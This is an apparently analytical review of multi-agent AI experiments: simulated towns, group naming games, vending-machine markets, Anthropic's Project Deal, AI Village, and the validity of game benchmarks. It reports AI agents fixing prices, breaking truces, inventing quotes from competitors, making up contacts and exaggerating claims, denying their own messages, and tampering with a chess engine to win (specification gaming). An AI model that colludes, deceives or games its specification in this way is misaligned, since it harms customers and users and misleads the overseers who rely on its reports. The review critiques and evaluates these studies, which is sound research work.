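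Agents on the same model also behaved very differently in the mixed town. Of the three Gemini agents there, Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, together 91% of the town's 237, while Anchor committed only three. Anchor was also much less active, but its violation rate was still only 0.6%, compared with 7.8% for Flora. This thirteenfold difference is larger than Grok's fall between towns, and it is especially surprising because Anchor had the instructions to create conflict.

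The comparison between towns also mixes up the effects of neighbours and roles. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one. Suppose that, in a town of Grok agents, two quarrelsome roles have a violation rate of 15% and the other eight have a rate of 2%. If all ten are equally active, the average is 4.6%. If three of the quieter agents moved to another town and behaved the same way, Grok's rate there would be 2%. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the logs to compare the same three agents in both towns.

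Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's model matters more than its role. They point out that the risk researcher, Kade, had a violation rate of 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in Grok's town. But the neighbours differed as well as the model, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Kade, a Claude agent, committed all three of Claude's violations in a single episode. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. On the company's website, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics", but the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. The episode shows that an agent that was peaceful in one town can retaliate in another. It is weaker evidence that Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, since it committed no other violations in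 4,122 actions.

The researchers also describe the town's majority inconsistently. They suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained Grok's agents, but say the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". In fact, eight of the town's ten agents committed only 21 violations between them.

Their other evidence is that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which they suggest could reflect growing restraint. But according to the company's website, crime levelled off when seven of the agents died, which is a simpler explanation. Neighbours probably affect behaviour, as Kade's retaliation suggests, but this study can't show how large the effect is or whether it would appear again.

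### What one run per town can support

Akkil and colleagues say they did not intend to rank the models. They list several limits: they reported one representative run per town, always used the same ten roles, and chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. They ran each set-up "several times" and found the same general behaviour, but do not give the number of runs or the range of results.

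Some of the researchers' conclusions are still too strong for this evidence. They write that the towns fell into a small number of distinct types, but they gave the five towns five different labels. At least one label also seems wrong. They labelled GPT-5-mini's town "dysfunction", which they define for towns whose population survives, but its agents died, so by their own definition it was a "collapse".

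The Emergence World study also suggests that behaviour in the first week can predict how a town ends, but two of the five towns had already died out by then. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to predict the outcomes of new runs before they finish.

Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict describes it as a developer of AI agents for businesses and of the systems that coordinate them. On its website, the company concludes that future AI systems will need "formally verified" safety systems, meaning software mathematically proven to enforce certain rules. The study didn't test such a system in any of its five towns, so the results can't show how well one would work, though the advice may be good.

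### How headlines changed the findings

Emergence AI's list of press coverage, *Emergence coverage*, contains 47 pieces about the study, and many of the headlines made stronger claims than the paper. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), called Claude "the safest" in its headline, which turns the study into the ranking that its authors had ruled out and ignores the lies in Claude's town. The same headline says that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct, so readers could easily assume that the crimes caused the deaths.

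Other coverage misdescribed the experiment. Riethmüller's *Research simulation*, on the German news site Heise, presented it as a test of how AI models "would rule the world", but the agents governed a town of ten with no human population. In November, Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026) described the towns as "closed virtual environments", although the agents had live news and internet access.

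The company encouraged some of the more dramatic coverage. Verdict quotes its claim to have found the "first recorded instance" of an AI agent choosing to end its own existence. The agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described the decision in its diary as an act of agency. A single vote doesn't establish a tendency, and what the vote means depends on whether Mira treated the town as fiction.

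### Follow-up runs

Hyland-Wood and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication on 30 November 2026. They had asked Emergence for its software but got no reply before they finished their paper, so they rebuilt the town from the published prompts, rules and logs. Their version had only 39 tools and ran for two or three simulated days, with energy and other time-based rules sped up fivefold. They used a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available.

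They completed 79 main runs, which show how much results can vary by chance. In their first three runs without enforcement, the agents committed 33, 4 and 0 crimes. In a later set of five runs under one set of rules, the totals were 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2. These five totals average 52, with a standard deviation of about 52. With that much variation, an evaluator would need roughly 15 runs to estimate the average to within half its value, since (1.96 × 52/26)² ≈ 15. Longer runs might vary less, but a single run per town can't show whether they do.

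In the second of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' four studies, one agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90%) in the rebuilt town. The researchers attribute this mainly to Anchor's instructions to create conflict. A crime total for such a town may therefore depend heavily on how one model interprets one role description. Anchor committed few crimes when running on Gemini in the original mixed town, which suggests that the same description can have very different effects.

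These runs don't independently confirm that Grok is violent, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted their town during trial runs until it resembled Emergence's violent Grok town, partly by increasing the rewards for crime. They also designed the enforcement software they were testing. Neither fact explains the variation between runs with identical rules.

Emergence has run a second season, which was under way in July according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). The company had planned to use stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. According to 杨, in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the season had seven towns and lasted 16 days. The researchers introduced phishing attacks and false information to see how the agents would respond. In one case, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.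 Other agents developed a language that human observers found hard to understand.

The second season addresses a different question from the first. It added staged attacks and changed the number of towns, so comparing the seasons would not isolate the effect of the newer models. To measure the effect of an attack, the researchers would need to run matching towns without it.

### What a repeat should change

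A better version of the experiment would make these changes:

- **Use more runs.** Shorter runs would make this cheaper, since the original towns already differed clearly within a week. A few long runs would still be useful for slower effects, such as Kade's retaliation on the tenth day.
- **Rotate the roles.** In four mixed towns, researchers could assign each role to a different model each time, so that every model plays every role once. They should then repeat the whole set.
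- **Change only the neighbours.** To test normative drift, they could keep the same three Grok agents in the same roles and vary the model behind the other seven.
- **Test the prompts.** Some towns should use neutral role and tool descriptions. The current prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on, which could influence its behaviour, so some towns should leave this out.
- **Separate survival from conduct.** Giving agents enough energy in some towns would show whether they commit crimes because they need credits. Making complaints effective in others would show whether enforcement matters.
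- **Control outside information.** The platform can switch off live news, weather and internet access. Researchers could give every town the same recorded news instead.
- **Fix the measures in advance.** The plan should say whether threats count as crimes and declared experiments as deception. The results should include rates per living agent per day as well as totals.
- **Use an independent judge.** Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. A judge from another developer would reduce the risk of favouritism, but researchers would still need to check its verdicts against the records.

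## Group experiments, agent villages and simulated markets

Emergence World gave its agents a detailed town to live in but reported only one run for each model. Other experiments differ in how much control they give up for realism. In tightly controlled games, agents choose between two words, and researchers can repeat the game thousands of times. Simulated markets let agents bargain and lie, but each run takes far more computation. AI Village is closer to real life. Its agents have worked on the open internet since April 2025, and nobody can replay what happened.

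### Two words and up to 10,000 agents

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how groups of identical agents settle on a shared word. In its "naming game", two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns its partner's choice, and it remembers its last five meetings. The prompt doesn't mention the wider group.

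The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 pairs of words with social associations, such as "straight" and "gay". Asking a model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups. But with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 different memories. So the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each memory, then ran the game from those tables. The results closely matched those from groups of real models. Using the tables let them run the game 1,000 times with 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair, and study groups of up to about 10,000.

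They compared the word an agent preferred before any meetings with the word its group settled on, and found three kinds of departure:

- **Amplification:** groups strengthened a preference that single agents already had, such as "Mexican" over "American".
- **Induction:** single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal:** single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

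Agents with no initial preference can still form a biased group if they react unevenly to what they remember. Suppose agents choose evenly between two words at the start, but an agent that has seen both equally often picks word A 55% of the time. Agents with mixed memories then pick A slightly more often, and those choices enter other agents' memories and influence what they pick next. A few early coincidences can determine which word a small group adopts before this effect builds up, but in a large group the coincidences average out and the uneven reaction determines the result.

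Groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Testing one agent would have shown no bias. A single run with ten agents would have had a 28% chance of ending in "White", and even thousands of runs at that size would have shown only a moderate leaning toward "African".

Results at one group size are also a poor guide to other sizes. For one combination of model and words, the outcome became certain with just two agents, while another combination needed around 10,000. Two combinations stopped reaching agreement in large groups. Models that behave similarly as individuals can behave differently in groups. The four models had nearly the same individual tendencies between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

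Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" only to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what their group chooses. Neither word in the game is the right answer, so the game can't show that a group has departed from human values. A group could even improve on its members by overriding their bias.

The drawback of this much control is that the agents have no task, no reason to prefer either word and no one unlike themselves to interact with. To avoid triggering the model's safety training, the prompt also asks it to predict what "Player 1" will do instead of making it the player. A model might choose differently when acting for itself. When the researchers let agents add short justifications, induction still occurred and still grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversal does too.

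The four models are old, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three others, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents choosing between opinions. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed steady or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat easier to lock into an opinion that their members would not have chosen alone.

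### Price-fixing among vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, by the start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. According to TechFeed, the score is the final bank balance, and one run can use 60 to 100 million tokens. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the headline score as an average over five runs.

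Vending-Bench Arena places vending machines run by several models at the same location, where the models can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. In one round, according to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, and also earned less. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

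In the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol and its two competitors were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers wanted 90 bottles and always bought the cheapest, the three would each earn 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 by sharing the sales equally at $2.15. By charging a cent less, Sol could earn 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 until the others responded.

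Sol finished that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. RuntimeWire, whose article was TechFeed's source, claimed in the headline that Opus 5 colluded with rivals to win the simulation. By the article's own figures, Opus 5 came second in the Arena. It came first in the single-player version, with an average of $11,182, but that version had no rival models.

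TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. A model that joins more truces has more chances to break one, so an evaluator should also report the share of truces each model broke. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, which is clearer evidence of deception because it doesn't depend on how often the model was offered a deal.

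The prompt did invite hard dealing, since it tells each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, and nothing else affects the score. But it doesn't tell the models to fix prices or lie, and some did well without doing either. According to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds (reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman has an interest in that comparison, though the results come from Andon Labs.

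Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar schemes, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain the collusion either. In a separate auction experiment, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used its message channel to form a cartel, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

The Arena therefore provides evidence of how models differ when told to win by almost any means, but not of how they would run a shop under ordinary instructions. An evaluator could test their ordinary behaviour by repeating the same market with a prompt that asks for a profit within the law. If collusion disappeared, the original wording would be mostly responsible, but a model that still colluded would be a risk even for a careful employer. Comparisons with a developer's own tests need the same caution.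 Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, but a model that rarely deceives across many tests may still do so often in a simulation that rewards it.

### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of people. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

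Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The staff exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Because the people and goods stayed the same, Anthropic could compare prices for the same item under different agents. The median price was $12. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these raw averages exaggerate the difference because the deals involved different items.

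Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, at 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. People's rankings of their overall results support it less strongly. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them. Chance could explain that split, but if 61% of people really did prefer Opus's results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about one time in six.

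Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these employees had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for their higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions, for sellers or buyers. Instructions may still matter in the Vending-Bench Arena, where the prompt sets the goal and not just the bargaining style.

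Anthropic reports no price-fixing, but the market offered little opportunity for it because colleagues were selling mostly one-off belongings and the company had not made the market especially competitive. While arranging a free day out with a dog, one agent falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The agent had nothing to gain from the claim, so it is poor evidence of a tendency to cheat, but a real customer might have believed it.

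Project Deal is more lifelike than the Arena because people had to live with the results, but its participants were volunteers from one company. Anthropic also couldn't repeat the market indefinitely, since it relied on real people and their belongings.

### A village on the open internet

AI Village, run by the charity AI Digest, has few of these boundaries. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually set a new goal each week, such as holding an event or selling merchandise. After every 40 actions, the village prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then continues with only its new and older notes.

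The AI Village began with four agents working two hours each weekday. By the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals that year. Viewers could join the chat at first, but the organisers later closed it to see what the agents would do alone. The agents now need approval before contacting people who haven't contacted them first.

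The agents have had some successes, including raising about $2,000 for charity and bringing 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. They have also made group mistakes that a test of one model would be unlikely to reveal. While planning the event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts, but no such list existed. The other agents agreed with o3, and the search for the list wasted more than eight hours.

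Kozobarich describes a false claim that grew with each retelling. The agents offered Heifer International, a charity, a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Heifer sent a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check over 100 million people.

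In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur in a game, then denied having said so. Another agent showed the group the timestamped record, but the denial still made them doubt the evidence.

Tekofsky's team also searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to invent information and then did so. This count leaves out false statements made without a stated intention. For example, o3 often filled gaps with made-up data and later treated them as real, so its reasoning would contain no plan to deceive.

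### Why the village produces hypotheses

Tekofsky calls the village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. Each model normally has only one long-running copy with one set of memories, so a habit could come from the model or from something that happened to that copy months earlier. The organisers say they notice only a fraction of what the agents do, and the incidents they write about are likely to be the most striking.

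Conditions changed even when AI Village repeated a goal. Its *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer, more capable agents raised only $510 for charity, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, but by 2026 they could no longer join the chat and were less excited by an AI fundraiser. The newer agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. The two totals therefore can't show whether the models became better or worse at fundraising.

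The agents may not treat the village as real. By late 2025, they more often assumed that they were in training or a test, and Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation". Access to the open internet makes a setting more lifelike, but agents can still suspect that they are being evaluated.

### Many short runs or one long one

Many short runs are a better use of resources when an evaluator already has a specific question, such as whether a prompt increases price-fixing or whether one model gets better prices than another. A long run is worthwhile when the behaviour takes time to develop, as memory errors do, or when nobody yet knows what to look for.

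A long run can also suggest questions to test in short ones. In one village competition to play the most games, agents announced which games they were beating and others copied them. AI Digest then repeated the goal without the chat, and the agents stuck with the first game they tried. AI Digest has also given some village goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group.

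A similar experiment could be based on the imaginary contact list. An evaluator would have one agent in a group of four claim that a useful document exists, then count the runs in which all three of the others accept the claim without seeing the document. In half of the runs, the prompt would tell agents to open a document before relying on it. If this instruction cut the share of runs in which all three accept the claim from 70% to 30%, about 24 runs with the instruction and 24 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 of each.

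The smaller experiment is affordable: 48 two-hour runs with four agents would cost about $3,000. This estimate is based on the village's costs in June 2026, which were about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents working 20 hours a week, or at most about $8 per agent per hour. The evaluator should then repeat the test with larger groups, because Flint and colleagues found that outcomes can change with group size.

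Evaluators can also use the village's saved memories for such experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly noted software errors in its memory and came to blame bugs for its own misclicks. An evaluator could give the same task to 20 copies of the model with those notes and 20 without them. If only the copies with the notes blamed the software, the habit would come from the agent's history, and clearing its memory might fix it.

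## Checking whether results carry over beyond the game

People want to know whether a model will reason well and behave honestly in ordinary use. Few need one that can play Werewolf or live in a simulated town, so evaluators have to check whether the skill and conduct a model shows in those settings carry over.

### Construct validity

A card-game benchmark for "strategic reasoning" has low construct validity if models can score well by remembering poker charts, because the scores are then poor evidence of reasoning. Bean and colleagues divide construct validity into several narrower kinds, four of which are especially useful for games:

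- Content validity is high if the tasks cover every important part of the quality. Chess covers planning, for example, but not reasoning about hidden facts.
- Predictive validity is high if the scores predict later performance, such as results at work.
- Convergent validity is high if the scores agree with other tests of the same quality.
- Discriminant validity is high if the scores agree much less with tests of different qualities.

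Suppose scores on a planning game have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on both a planning test and a vocabulary test. The game has convergent validity but no discriminant validity, and it may just measure how good a model is overall. Most benchmark makers don't collect the evidence to find out. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, their makers compared 35% with similar benchmarks and 31% with a more realistic setting.

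A model can also reach a correct answer without reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to follow a familiar pattern. The paper recommends checking whether a model's written steps are valid and whether they reflect how it reached its answer. The same argument applies to games, since a model may also win by following a familiar pattern.

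In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of six well-known video games, models tended to score higher on the courtroom game Ace Attorney if their output resembled transcripts that fans had posted online. The researchers then masked the characters' names, paraphrased the script and required the models to reason. After these changes, scores were no longer linked to similarity with the transcripts, and the models' ranking instead followed the judged quality of their reasoning.

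### Correlations with other tests

lmgame-Bench also compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 benchmarks. Results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes without trapping them, correlated strongly with scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Results in Ace Attorney correlated with scores on language benchmarks. But with only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and comparing five of the games with 20 benchmarks produces 100 correlations, some of which could be coincidental.

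They also tried to predict each game's ranking of the models from five kinds of benchmark. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for Sokoban, but the formula had six adjustable numbers to fit eight models, so a close fit is weak evidence. For Super Mario Bros. and the number puzzle 2048, the correlation was 0.30 or less.

Later studies report both very high and fairly low correlations between game results and other measures of AI models. In *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), an AI model rebuilt 100 popular phone and computer games, which seven models and 106 people then played for two minutes each. The models' results had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of capability, a finding that the researchers call preliminary. Because there were only seven models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.64 to 0.99. The top six models did not differ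 significantly from one another, so much of the correlation may depend on the one model that was clearly behind. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), which is based on the television series Squid Game, found a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. Its researchers suggest that the two may measure largely separate abilities, but noisy scores would also lower the correlation.

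The largest of these comparisons, *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 models on 1,000 visual puzzles, such as counting stacked blocks, and on 400 questions about real photographs and videos that called for similar reasoning. The correlation between the two scores was 0.935. However, the models ranged from ones small enough to run on a phone to GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost any two tests would rank GPT-5.6 Sol above the small ones. The order of the four best models is much less consistent between the two sets of questions. The averages below are calculated from the paper's category scores.

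| Model | Puzzles | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is 15 points ahead of Gemini on the puzzles but slightly behind it on the real-world questions, a gap that could be due to chance. Qwen scores lowest of the four on the puzzles but beats Claude by about eight points on the real-world questions. A buyer choosing among these four models would therefore learn little from the puzzle scores.

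Liu, Feng and colleagues also tested whether a solved puzzle helps a model answer a real-world question. They added one randomly chosen solved puzzle to the prompts of four models. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on questions about rules and constraints, fell by 4.9 points on questions about fine visual detail, and fell by 1.3 points overall. Scores on two kinds of task can therefore be highly correlated even when examples of one do not help with the other.

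### Newer models are better at almost everything

A correlation across models may show only that newer models are better overall. If models from 2026 beat models from 2024 at both poker and biology, poker scores will predict biology scores even if the two share no particular skill.

Evaluators can estimate how much of a correlation remains after allowing for age. Let g be the game score, t the score on another test and d the release date. The partial correlation is

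r(g,t given d) = (r_gt − r_gd × r_td) / √((1 − r_gd²)(1 − r_td²))

Suppose game and test scores each correlate at 0.8 with release date and at 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation between the scores, controlling for release date, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17, so release date accounts for most of the apparent relationship.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured this effect on 12 benchmarks, using 96 model configurations with complete results. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a stronger pattern in a smaller set of 19 models and five benchmarks, where one component explained 90% of the variation.

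Adjusting for date solves only part of the problem. In Zhu's data, it lowered the main factor's share by only 14.9 percentage points, so a strong general factor remained. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are often more skilled. However, Zhu found that three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation slightly better than one factor did, so the benchmarks also measure some more specific abilities.

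Evaluators can usefully check how much a game benchmark improves predictions beyond a general index. Shadarevian and colleagues checked this for generated betting games by controlling for LMArena. Evaluators can also compare models of similar age and overall strength, although the correlation will then usually be lower and require more models to measure.

### Training on games and testing elsewhere

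Training experiments avoid the problem of comparing old models with new ones because researchers can test the same model before and after it practises a game. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its more successful responses more likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by having them play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a negotiation over resources. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7%.

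Other studies used different training material. *lmgame-Bench* trained a model on small Sokoban boards. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used logic puzzles and no mathematics, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used moves ranked by a search procedure. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters.

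| Study | Test outside the training games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lmgame-Bench* | Stacking blocks in two dimensions | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| | Online shopping tasks | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| | Grade-school mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| | Database programming | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* | Hard olympiad problems, solved at least once in 32 attempts | 16.0% | 36.0% |
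| *Self-Play Search Distillation* | Average of six mathematics tests | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| *GlyphBench* | Short reasoning problems | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| | Competition mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| | Fixing software bugs | 9.6% | 7.2% |

The gains are largest on tasks that resemble the training games or for models with little previous training. In SPIRAL, models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length improved much less. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning gained 1.4. The games may therefore partly teach a model with little previous training to use abilities it already has, which it would otherwise learn to do in later training.

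Gains in mathematics can also be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers blame the training method, and the dispute is unresolved.

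Liu, Yu and colleagues partly addressed this objection. When they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, its reasoning did not improve, so arbitrary rewards alone are unlikely to explain their results. But three of their five models are from the Qwen family, and several of their tests are old enough that they could have leaked into the training data.

Replication has been uneven. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's public code on the same small Qwen model. The trained model scored 45% on the mathematics test AMC-23, and the untrained one scored 50%. The original study had found a rise from 42% to 62%. Feng and colleagues' own method, which gives extra reward for abstract reasoning, reached 60%. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the five-point drop is two answers. They also report doubling the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 10% to 20%, which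 is three more correct answers out of 30.

The GlyphBench experiment has better controls. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained copies of the model on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 programming problems, then gave all the versions the same 3,100 reasoning problems. The model trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance variation in the questions but not in training, since they ran each kind of training only once. They found no clear change in competition mathematics or software engineering.

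Together, these experiments are good evidence that practising games can improve related kinds of reasoning, at least in small models, but the evidence that it helps with professional work is weak. The experiments also address a different question from the correlation studies, since practising poker might improve a model's mathematics even if today's poker rankings don't help predict which model is best at mathematics.

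### Does chess help people in other subjects?

People have also tested for decades whether what schoolchildren learn from a game carries over to other skills. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies and found that pupils who took chess lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than those who did not. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the excitement of doing something different could explain part of the benefit.

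*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools. A year after the lessons ended, pupils in the chess schools did no better in mathematics than pupils in the other schools. Language models learn differently from children, so this result does not predict what game training will do for models. It does show why a before-and-after gain needs to be checked against a comparison group given an equally engaging alternative.

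### The same game in different words

When a game is used to evaluate a model's conduct, the main threat to validity is that the model may respond to the game's wording as well as its rules. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. An evaluator can present a game with these same payoffs as a business deal, a talk between friends or a diplomatic summit.

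Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models*, examine how three models, now old, respond to the story and the points in four games. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story and showed little understanding of the underlying strategic problem. GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the story and the points. How often a model cooperates in one version of a game is therefore poor evidence of how cooperative it is in general.

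Some patterns are more stable. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), models played many rounds with the same partner. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but after a partner defected once, it never cooperated again. It also had trouble taking turns in a game where the players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to agree. These patterns held up in robustness checks. But GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, so even a stable pattern may depend on how the evaluator asks for a decision.

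*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) found that models' choices in such games also varied with the language of the prompt and the personality it assigned. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to wording, so evaluators should measure the effect again for each model.

### Cheating at chess

In February 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models cheated when given access to a computer and told to beat a much stronger chess engine (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*). OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts, or 37%, and won seven games that way. With that many attempts, the true rate of tampering attempts could be anywhere from about 29% to 46%.

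*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that the reasoning models o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 tampered without any suggestion that they should, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. The hint greatly changes what the result means, because a model may take it as permission to look for another way to win.

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal instruction in a way its author did not intend. A model told only to "win" might treat the computer as part of the puzzle, so the study is stronger evidence that models will take an unintended route than that they will knowingly break a rule. An evaluator could distinguish between these by telling the model to win only through legal moves. A model that still tampered would be knowingly disobeying, unless it had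 missed or misunderstood the instruction.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a wider set of test environments and found specification gaming in models from every leading AI company. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, and so did giving them more reasoning effort. Standard countermeasures applied during use did not eliminate it.

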